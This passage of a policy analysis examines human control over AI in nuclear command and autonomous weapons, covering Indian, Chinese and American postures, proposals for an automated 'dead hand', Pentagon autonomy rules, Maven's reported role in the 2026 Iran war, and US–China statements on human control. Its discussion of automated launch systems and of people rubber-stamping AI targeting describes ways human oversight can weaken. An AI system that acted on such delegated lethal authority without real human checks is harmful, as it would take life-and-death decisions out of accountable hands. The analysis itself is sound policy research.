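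In UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2025, India said human judgement and oversight were essential. It has made no detailed public commitment on nuclear command, and its AI officials are reluctant to discuss the subject. Retired officers have been more willing to call for human oversight, openness and measures to build confidence between rivals.

### India and China compared

India, a democracy, and China, a one-party state, share a no-first-use pledge, a history of storing warheads apart from missiles, and political leaders who keep nuclear decisions away from field commanders. Tight control over nuclear weapons therefore does not require an authoritarian government. Both countries' leaders have excluded soldiers from nuclear decisions to keep the army subordinate to civilian elected leaders in India and to the Communist Party in China.

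| | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who can authorize use | Elected civilian leaders | Top party leaders |
| No-first-use pledge | Exception for biological or chemical attack | No stated exceptions |
| Change in posture | Sealed canisters and submarines | Loaded silos, warning satellites and submarines |
| Arrangements if leaders die | Approved in 2003, details secret | None known |
| AI in the decision to launch | No public evidence | No public evidence |

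The countries differ most in how they have prepared for the death of their leaders. In 2003 India's cabinet announced that it had approved alternate chains of command for nuclear retaliation. Outsiders have found no equivalent in China. India's announcement does not identify who would take over, so it could hide serious weaknesses, but it shows that the government was willing to say publicly that someone other than the leader could order retaliation.

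Political systems may explain this difference. Elected leaders expect to be succeeded, and a plan for who gives orders after a prime minister's death need not create a rival. In an autocracy, naming a successor can be dangerous for the leader, as Smith and Bernstein argue in Kim's case. An autocrat who refuses to name one must authorize officers in advance, rely on a prepared order or a machine, or accept that a decapitation strike might succeed. China appears to have accepted that risk, while North Korea appears to rely on a prepared order.

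Autocracy may make automation more attractive by making it harder to pass authority to a human successor, even if the ruler does not want a machine to decide. Pakistan is a partial exception among states without secure civilian control, because its army can keep authority within its own ranks when a commander dies.

Regime type explains recent changes in posture less well. India and China have different political systems, but both are adding submarines and missiles that can launch more quickly because they want forces that can survive an attack. China has gone further towards launch on warning, and its satellites and large radars also give it more data for AI to process. If India built a similar warning network, it would face the same pressure to automate the identify and assess steps, though elected leaders would still make the final decision.

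Public promises do not follow regime type either. Saalman notes that China joined the United States in 2024 in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while India has largely avoided such commitments. Neither China nor India endorsed the 2023 declaration on responsible military AI, which 58 countries supported, or the 2024 one, which 63 supported. India's silence is weak evidence that it wants automated nuclear weapons, because it could also reflect a long habit of secrecy and a reluctance to accept limits written by others.

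## The United States

In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear attack, while the army teaches junior officers to make their own decisions in conventional war. The government has never pledged no first use, and it keeps about 400 land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes. China, by contrast, traditionally combined a no-first-use pledge with keeping its warheads in storage, and its ruling party was reluctant to give field commanders much discretion. If politics and military posture shape how much a state delegates to machines, the two countries should delegate to different degrees.

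### Presidential authority and pre-delegation

The president needs nobody's consent to use nuclear weapons. A military aide carries a briefcase of attack options, and advisers may join a conference call, but neither the defence secretary nor Congress can veto the order. Officers should refuse an illegal order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of the command that runs American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that he would have declined to proceed with an order he thought unlawful, but when a senator asked what would happen next, he could not say.

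For part of the Cold War, presidents shared the authority to use nuclear weapons with commanders. Eisenhower approved this pre-delegation in 1957, Kennedy and Johnson kept it, and the instructions grew to cover the president's death or disappearance during an attack. In 2012 the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published documents showing that until October 1968 the instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Johnson then approved new instructions that allowed a response against one country alone and ruled out a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

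The old instructions had the same weakness as an automatic system. Officials had written them in peacetime for a situation none of them had seen, and an officer who obeyed them might have destroyed a country that had done nothing.

Presidents also made the weapons harder to use without permission. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in 1960 found American bombs on lightly guarded allied aircraft, and in 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. His officials wanted to be able to fight a limited war, so they had to be sure no local commander could start an all-out war. Better communications and airborne command posts weakened the case for delegating authority in advance.

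The services resisted some of these controls. Missile submarines had no comparable lock until the 1990s. Blair, who had served as a launch officer, wrote that the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years to avoid delaying a launch, though the Air Force denies it. The government keeps secret whether any pre-delegation remains in effect.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

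Some strategists think the president's sole authority is of little use without time to exercise it. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that the American command system dates from a period when leaders had time to react before Soviet missiles arrived. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI could leave the president too little time to make a considered decision and get the order out. Lowther and McGiffin proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct the American response, using decisions the president had made beforehand.

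Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, noted the resemblance to the Soviet Perimeter system. Unlike Perimeter, a system meant to cope with shrinking warning times would have to act while the missiles were still in flight, which would expose it to false alarms like the one in 1983.

The idea found little support. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) replied that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that month that nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated to adopt AI. He was pressing the armed forces to adopt it almost everywhere else.

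The disagreement depends largely on how likely the United States is to fail to retaliate. In the earlier invented example, a leader with survivable forces had an expected loss of 0.345, against 1.2 for the machine. With the other figures unchanged, the machine becomes the better choice only if the leader has more than about a 22% chance of failing to respond to a real attack. The United States keeps several missile submarines hidden at sea at any time, so a chance that high is hard to believe if the worry is that an attack would destroy its weapons.

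The case for an automated system is more plausible if the worry is losing the president. A submarine that survives still needs an order, and an attack on Washington might kill the people entitled to give one. Lowther and McGiffin (2024) returned to this point in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, where they asked whether the command system would enable a timely and accurate decision after a launch or a detonation and answered, "We do not know." But American law already names the president's successors. Better communications for them would address the same danger without handing the decision to a machine, as would the delayed response that Winnefeld recommends.

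### The promise of human control

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, rejected automatic launch. It promised that a human would stay in the loop wherever an action was critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made nearly the same commitment in a paper for the United Nations that year. According to Shanahan, a draft of the State Department's later declaration on responsible military AI also included the commitment, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

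The promise to keep a human in the loop is hardest to meet in informing the president. American doctrine divides nuclear command into force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Software could inform the president through at least the first three, and the promise does not exclude AI from any of them. The human in the loop at each could be an analyst who checks every warning or one who forwards whatever the screen shows. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any generative AI behind the assessments used to develop nuclear options. Disclosure would at least let a president know what to question.

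The United States made two further commitments in 2024, besides a joint statement with China. In October, a framework accompanying Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 prohibited federal agencies from using AI to remove the human from these nuclear decisions. In December, Congress declared in the annual defence act, without attaching a penalty, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action.

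President Trump then removed at least part of this structure. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, rescinds Memorandum-25 "and associated guidance", which appears to include the October 2024 prohibition. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it provides for a classified annex that might. Nothing in the public text suggests that the administration wants automatic launch. Still, the rescission shows how easily one president can withdraw another's limit, perhaps without considering it.

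A statute would last longer. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence act, finished by a Senate committee on 10 June, that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban would be firmer than the 2022 promise but much narrower, because it covers authorizing nuclear use and leaves out most of the "informing". The committee did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal for a separate ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. The act was still a bill on 8 December, the date on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

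As of late 2026, American policy on human control of nuclear weapons consists of a posture statement from a previous administration, a declaration by Congress and the testimony of generals. None of these would physically stop a launch. The president's sole authority to order one is probably a stronger obstacle to automation, because no one can delegate the decision to a machine unless the president agrees to give it up.

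### What Directive 3000.09 requires

A Pentagon policy that even senior officers have misunderstood governs conventional weapons. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said the armed forces lacked the authority to take humans out of the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the research institute CSIS, says he was wrong because American policy contains no such rule.

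The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Designers must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when a weapon uses force. For a missile battery under attack, that might mean deciding to switch on automatic mode.

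The main safeguard is that senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive it. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases from very fast or numerous attacks. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover laboratory work or early experiments. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency.

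In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider, Horowitz argued that rules on the use of force do more to keep people involved in battle than the directive does. Whatever the weapon, a commander has to distinguish civilians from combatants and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. On this view, the person who activates an autonomous weapon remains responsible for the result, much like a pilot who fires a radar-seeking missile that cannot be recalled.

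The American system centralizes approval of autonomous weapons but leaves much of their use to commanders. This fits mission command, under which commanders choose how to reach an objective and so can also choose when to turn a weapon on. The system does not guarantee that a person will look at each target.

Outsiders find the safeguard hard to assess. After the 2023 revision, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress's audit office, which had more access, found in an October 2026 report that Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The projects it surveyed included weapons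 that recognize targets or see through camouflage.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum also ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy previously had no fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews could keep the rules up to date with the technology, but they also give officials more chances to relax them. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns that a rapid rewrite might shorten testing or leave commanders less room for judgement. The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

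The Senate committee wanted to write the phrase about human judgment into law and make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, interrupt it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. Yet the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy. It assigned a testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, though the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

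In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for Congress to pass the legislation needed to create it. The command would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, with a first working capability due by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) obtained an internal memo, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, under which the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

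### Maven and the war on Iran

Much of the AI that American forces used in their largest recent war would fall outside both the directive's review and a ban on autonomous weapons. Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is a decision-support tool, and people still formally approve the strikes. It combines intelligence from many sources on a commander's screen and, as Horowitz told Schneider, may offer increasingly specific recommendations.

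The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one target every 86 seconds, but the rate alone does not show how long people spent on each. If ten teams had shared the work equally, each would have had about 14 minutes per target, and 50 teams would have had about 72 minutes. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets long before the war.

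Even good checks miss some errors, so a force that strikes more targets will hit more wrong ones. If the intelligence is wrong about 1% of 1,000 targets and human reviewers catch half of the errors, five wrong targets remain. At the same rates, a force that struck 100 targets a day would hit a wrong one every two days on average.

An American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

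Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

These explanations are compatible. If an old record listed the building as a military site, software could have passed the mistake on quickly and a person could have approved it in good faith. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was in a similar position. But if officers ignored warnings, someone knew enough to stop the strike, and faster software is only part of the explanation. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell how much difference AI made.

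At a September hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Horowitz is concerned about senior leaders, who may know little about AI and trust it too much. The training and standard procedures that soldiers who operate weapons have do not necessarily apply to these leaders.

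In a system like Maven, the people who set the pace largely determine how effective a safeguard human approval is. A general who demands 1,000 targets a day roughly determines how much attention each one gets, even if the rules about who approves them stay the same.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, a private company, sought assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can cut a supplier off from defence work.

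The courts have disagreed over this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing on 13 October. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

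Horowitz thinks the dispute is unnecessary. Anthropic accepts that autonomous weapons can make sense but thinks its language models are not reliable enough to run them. Horowitz agrees about the models, doubts they would pass the Pentagon's review, and told Schneider that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon had not been asking for such weapons. An autonomous weapon generally has to work without a data link, so a model that runs only in a distant data centre could not control one, though it could still help choose targets. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons would therefore not have affected the reported use of Claude in Maven.

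The government's fear has some basis, because a supplier that can alter or withdraw a model during a war has some control over the armed forces without a mandate from voters. Trump's June memorandum requires that no company be able to block, disable or materially change AI that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, subject to temporary waivers. An autocrat who replaced officers with software would have the same worry about engineers. The American government has reacted much as the distrust argument would predict, even though its officers are not under suspicion.

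The appeals court's ruling leaves the executive to decide whether autonomous weapons are acceptable, and it discourages companies from insisting on their own terms. Another supplier could still refuse to sell, but the Pentagon could then buy from a competitor that sets fewer conditions.

### Do democracies keep humans in control more reliably?

A common claim is that democracies whose armies trust junior officers will keep people in control of machines more reliably than centralized states do. The White House makes a version of this claim in its June memorandum, accusing competitors of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and attributing public trust in the American armed forces to an unbroken chain of command and accountability. The American record allows a partial test of the claim, starting with who can change each limit on military AI.

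| Limit | Who set it | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the president orders nuclear use | Presidents | The president, by pre-delegating |
| A human stays in the loop for nuclear decisions | The Biden administration | Any later administration |
| AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards | Congress | Congress |
| Senior officials review autonomous weapons | The Pentagon | The Pentagon, which can also waive the review |
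| Claude does not run autonomous weapons | Anthropic sought it | The government refused it |

The executive branch sets most of these limits, so they depend on who is president more than the claim implies. China's leaders also set their own limits, and the two governments have similar positions on nuclear launch, in which people make the decision and AI may be used for the work that precedes it. The Soviet Union automated more than the United States. But as far as outsiders know, China automated less than the Soviet Union despite also having centralized leadership, so central control cannot be the whole explanation.

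The claim that centralized states are more willing to delegate is weaker for conventional weapons. Democracies were among the first to let machines fire without approval for each shot, in systems such as Phalanx and Patriot. Horowitz estimates that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, too many for the practice to be limited to centralized states.

Mission command could either limit or increase reliance on automated weapons. An officer used to exercising independent judgement is more likely to reject a bad recommendation, and the Navy's training for Aegis relied on that habit. The same officer may also have more freedom to switch a weapon to automatic. An army that distrusts its officers might reserve that decision for a higher headquarters, which could leave people more firmly in control until communications fail.

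Democracy has a clearer advantage in finding out what went wrong. American auditors reported that weapons projects had strayed from the guidelines, a senator demanded answers about the directive, journalists obtained internal memos, and a company took the government to court and won one of its cases. Nothing comparable is visible in China, where Lim found that *PLA Daily* never connects fear of punishment with bad data for AI. But because the United States publishes failures that China would hide, a count of known accidents would make China look safer.

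Discovering an error does not guarantee that it will be corrected. Nearly nine months after the war on Iran began, the Pentagon still had not given the public its account of Minab, and it was already building a new command to field autonomous weapons faster.

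## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement and limits on nuclear delegation

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not sign an agreement, and the statement appeared only in the two governments' accounts of the meeting. It is still the most specific limit on nuclear delegation that American and Chinese leaders have jointly accepted, and later proposals mostly build on it.

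### How China came to agree

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) notes that the Lima sentence echoes a 2022 paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted to a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In that paper, the three countries promised human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions.

American officials spent the next two years asking China to make a similar promise. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. In July 2024 China suspended arms-control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. That September it declined to endorse an international declaration on military AI, which repeated the "informing and executing" wording, but two months later Xi accepted the Lima sentence.

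China's dislike of nuclear talks explains part of the delay. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that China has long resisted formal discussions on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones. A promise about AI could have looked like a first step towards talks on warhead numbers and inspections. A single sentence at a summit avoided that risk because it did not provide for inspections or further meetings.

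The scope of the promise may have mattered too. In September China refused wording that covered "informing" decisions, and in November it accepted narrower wording that covered only the decision itself. It was then building the satellites and radars for launch on warning, and its researchers wanted software to process the data. Only the wider wording would have applied to that work. Timing may also have helped, since Biden was about to leave office and both leaders could benefit from a modest success. These explanations are compatible, and all are inferred from what China did and when.

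### What the wording leaves open

The seven steps of a decision to fire show how much narrower the Lima sentence is than the 2022 promise.

| Step | 2022 promise by three governments | Lima sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Detect, identify and assess | Human control where critical to informing the decision | Not mentioned |
| Propose, including the choice of targets | Human control where critical to informing the decision | Not mentioned |
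| Authorize | Human control | Human control |
| Transmit and execute | Human control where critical to executing the decision | Not mentioned |

Suppose software combines satellite and radar data, reports an attack with 98% confidence and recommends a list of targets. A leader with three minutes to decide approves the list, and a computer sends the order directly to the launch units. This process would comply with the Biden–Xi statement, even though the leader had no independent way to check the warning or the targets.

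The sentence also leaves open which human must have control. It could be a president, an officer in a bunker or the person who wrote the launch rules. Perimeter would probably comply if, as most accounts suggest, officers had to approve the final order. North Korea's prepared order might also comply, because Kim would have made the decision in advance. A government could even argue that a machine following its leader's written conditions was carrying out a human decision. Most people would call that automatic launch, but Biden and Xi did not agree on a definition that would settle the argument.

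The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the choices that come before it. Leaders could still let software recommend raising the alert level, fitting warheads to missiles or switching on a system like Perimeter. In a crisis, those choices could matter nearly as much as the decision to use a weapon.

The quoted sentence does not mention AI, so it covers simple launch rules that engineers write by hand as well as machine learning. A ban limited to AI might have missed Perimeter, which worked on simple rules.

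### What the promise cost China

Xi already reserves the launch decision for himself, and there is no evidence that China has ever planned to give it to a machine. The statement's use of "maintain" implies that humans already control that decision, so neither government had to change its weapons, training or procedures.

China did, however, give up the option of letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which might be most useful after a nuclear attack that killed or cut off its leaders. The Lima sentence rules this out, at least on an ordinary reading, but still allows officers to take over. In the earlier invented example of confirmed nuclear explosions, losing the machine option raises the expected loss by only about 5 for a leader willing to authorize officers in advance, but by about 33 for a leader who would never trust them.

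A ruler who both fears decapitation and distrusts the army therefore gives up the most by promising to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. China's leaders have shown signs of both. But they seem to have accepted the danger of decapitation for decades, so they may not have regarded handing that decision to a machine as a real option when they made the promise in Lima. Since then, Xi has purged much of the high command, and the killing of Iranian leaders in 2026 showed what a strike on a government can do. China could now be giving up more by keeping the promise than it did by making it.

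China also made a small diplomatic concession by discussing how a nuclear state should run its command system. It had said very little to the United States about this before, and American officials could now ask for more detail.

### A cheap promise or a stable one

A sceptic would say that a promise this easy to make reveals little about the government making it. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that China has no plan to automate its launch decision. Suppose also that a government without such a plan would certainly make the promise, and that a government with a secret plan would make it 80% of the time because nobody could check. The promise should then raise the analyst's estimate only to about 92%.

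But governments are more likely to keep promises that match what they already want. Inspectors matter most when one side would gain from cheating, and neither government appears to want a system that lets AI decide to use nuclear weapons. The control argument predicts this kind of agreement, which covers the decision leaders most want to keep for themselves.

Xi's promise may also restrain the PLA. Its engineers and officers follow the chairman's position, so anyone proposing automatic retaliation would now have to explain how it was consistent with what he said. Xi himself can still change the policy, so a public promise in a centralized system can restrain subordinates more than it restrains the leader who made it.

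Both interpretations can be right. The promise is weak evidence of China's intentions because China gave up little by making it, and it is likely to last as long as keeping it requires little sacrifice. Xi would have more reason to abandon it if he began to doubt that any trusted person would survive to order retaliation. Willingness to accept limits that require a real sacrifice, such as rules for the software used to produce warnings, would be better evidence of restraint.

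### China's no-first-use treaty

China's preferred limit on nuclear weapons is a mutual pledge not to use them first. In July 2024 China proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) negotiate a treaty not to use nuclear weapons first against one another, or issue a joint political statement to that effect. It had circulated a draft of such a treaty in 1994.

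The no-first-use proposal has some bearing on delegation, because a government that believed nobody would strike first would have less need to launch within minutes, and so less need for machines to speed up the process. But a pledge alone would not create that belief. The Soviet Union built Perimeter while following a no-first-use policy, and China is moving towards launch on warning without giving up its own pledge. A state could also accept no first use without accepting human control, or the reverse, since one limits when it may use nuclear weapons and the other limits how it decides to use them.

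The United States has reasons to keep human control of nuclear weapons separate from no first use. It has promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia, partly by keeping open the option of using nuclear weapons if an enemy were about to defeat them with conventional forces. A no-first-use treaty would remove that option and might lead some allies to want their own nuclear weapons. American officials have also questioned how the proposal fits with China's nuclear build-up. Linking the two issues would also make a limit that both governments find easy to accept wait for a no-first-use agreement, which Washington has always refused.

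A no-first-use treaty would restrict the United States far more than China, which has already made the pledge. Chinese officials may therefore see separate talks on human control as a way for Washington to choose the subjects that suit it. Xi continues to take the broadest position available. In November 2026 he called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons and their elimination, according to Meduza's *Xi Jinping calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons* (2026). That call commits China to very little in the near future, because no nuclear state expects elimination to happen soon.

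### From Lima to Shenzhen

Donald Trump succeeded Biden two months after the Lima meeting and met Xi in Busan in October 2025. The two leaders met three more times in 2026, first in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, where they promoted a "constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability", in the words of Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

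The two governments can easily agree on words without agreeing on their meaning. Americans usually take "strategic stability" to mean the nuclear balance, according to China-US Focus, while some Chinese commentators have taken "strategic" to refer to relations as a whole. The two governments could also understand "human control" differently.

Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September. Their governments established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text uses "AI" but is otherwise almost the same, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither passage mentions nuclear weapons. The governments also agreed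 to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) notes that the leaders still finished their talks without a formal agreement on AI.

The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, seemed to go further than the Lima statement. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced on television that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent first says the agreement covers "any military decisions", then that it bars AI from being autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that it requires a human to be involved before either side launches a "major military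 operation".

These are very different limits. The first could apply to every interceptor a warship fires in automatic mode. The last would allow a general to order an invasion and leave the individual attacks to machines. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", because a person who only switches on a system or watches a screen is still involved.

China's account also differs. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's view and does not mention military decisions or any agreement about them. The leaders may have agreed on more than Xinhua reported, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a military commitment. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes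 that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The Lima sentence is narrower than this understanding but firmer, because both governments published it in nearly the same words.

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three issued a declaration repeating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Renshaw and Hunnicutt report that the leaders promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date. The day before the meeting, Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) suggested that a commitment to such talks would be significant if it came with clear orders to officials to begin them, but the three apparently gave no such orders.

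*Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war as the subjects on which the three leaders agreed, but does not list AI. Russia had never publicly promised human control over nuclear use, and it seems not to have done so here either.

Formal arms control offers little help. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, but AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China, with just over 600 warheads, has less reason to accept limits than the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 each. A limit on delegation avoids this problem because it can apply equally to arsenals of any size.

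Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's position makes a detailed agreement less likely, but a short promise between leaders may suit him better than a treaty. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

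### The UN resolution on nuclear command

Countries without nuclear weapons have tried to widen the discussion. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Roughly 115 countries voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia.

The resolution covers the whole command system, including the warning and transmission steps that the Lima sentence omits. Nuclear states may be wary of it for that reason, because those are the steps where they most want to use AI. They may also object to other countries telling them how to run their most secret systems. The American vote is harder to explain by scope alone, since the United States had accepted human control over "informing and executing" in its own words three years earlier.

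General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. The vote showed that most governments want a broader limit than the one Biden and Xi agreed to, but the states that would have to apply it were not ready to accept it from the UN.

### Red lines and a hotline

*Advancing human control of military AI*, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published in September 2026, is the most direct attempt to build on the Lima statement. Its American author, Melanie Sisson, works at Brookings, and its Chinese author, Tianjiao Jiang, teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai. Both belong to an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. They wrote separate proposals, which AsiaOne summarizes.

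Sisson proposes that only humans be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or other strategically important infrastructure. This rule limits the authorize step of a cyberattack and is meant to protect the other side's ability to detect missiles and transmit orders. If Chinese warning satellites stopped working during a crisis, China's leaders might assume that an American first strike was beginning. They would not know whether an AI system had malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or done what American commanders wanted.

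Jiang proposes a similar ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems and a red line against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons. He also wants the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. This would fill the largest gap in the sentence agreed in Lima. Negotiators could test a definition by asking whether it permits Perimeter, an order prepared in advance, or a decision made in three minutes from fused data. The governments might avoid defining the term because a clear definition could rule out something they want to keep.

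Jiang's other main proposal is a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that a strange operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation, before the other treated it as an attack.

China's centralized system is an obstacle to crisis communication. Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, has questioned the value of the existing crisis line because Chinese officials would not take American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. According to AsiaOne, Freeman argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. Leaders who plan to launch on warning might have only minutes to respond. The party's control over its officers makes unauthorized nuclear use less likely, but it also makes it harder for an officer to use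 the phone to prevent a misunderstanding.

A possible solution is to approve a few messages in advance, such as "we did not order this" or "we are investigating," that a duty officer could send without waiting for the Politburo. The party might resist even this small delegation of authority. But a wrong message would do far less damage than a wrong launch, and the officer would have no power to make concessions.

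Neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings proposals. China has an obvious office to handle them, since its foreign ministry assigns AI and nuclear weapons to the same department. In the United States, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility. Chinese officials might therefore consider a proposal sooner, though they would not necessarily reach a decision faster.

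### A cap on the risk of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan think a promise to keep a human in the loop gives a false sense of security, because a person can approve an attack after software reports a threat that doesn't exist. They propose that governments limit the risk of an accidental launch, for example to one in 10 million a year, and let each state decide how to meet the limit.

They borrow the approach from nuclear power. By 1986, American regulators had set a goal that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. Engineers estimate such risks by mapping each chain of failures that could lead to an accident and multiplying the probabilities along it. Saltini and Pan suggest doing the same for nuclear command. One chain might begin when AI reports a threat that does not exist. For that chain,

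risk per year = n·a·b·c

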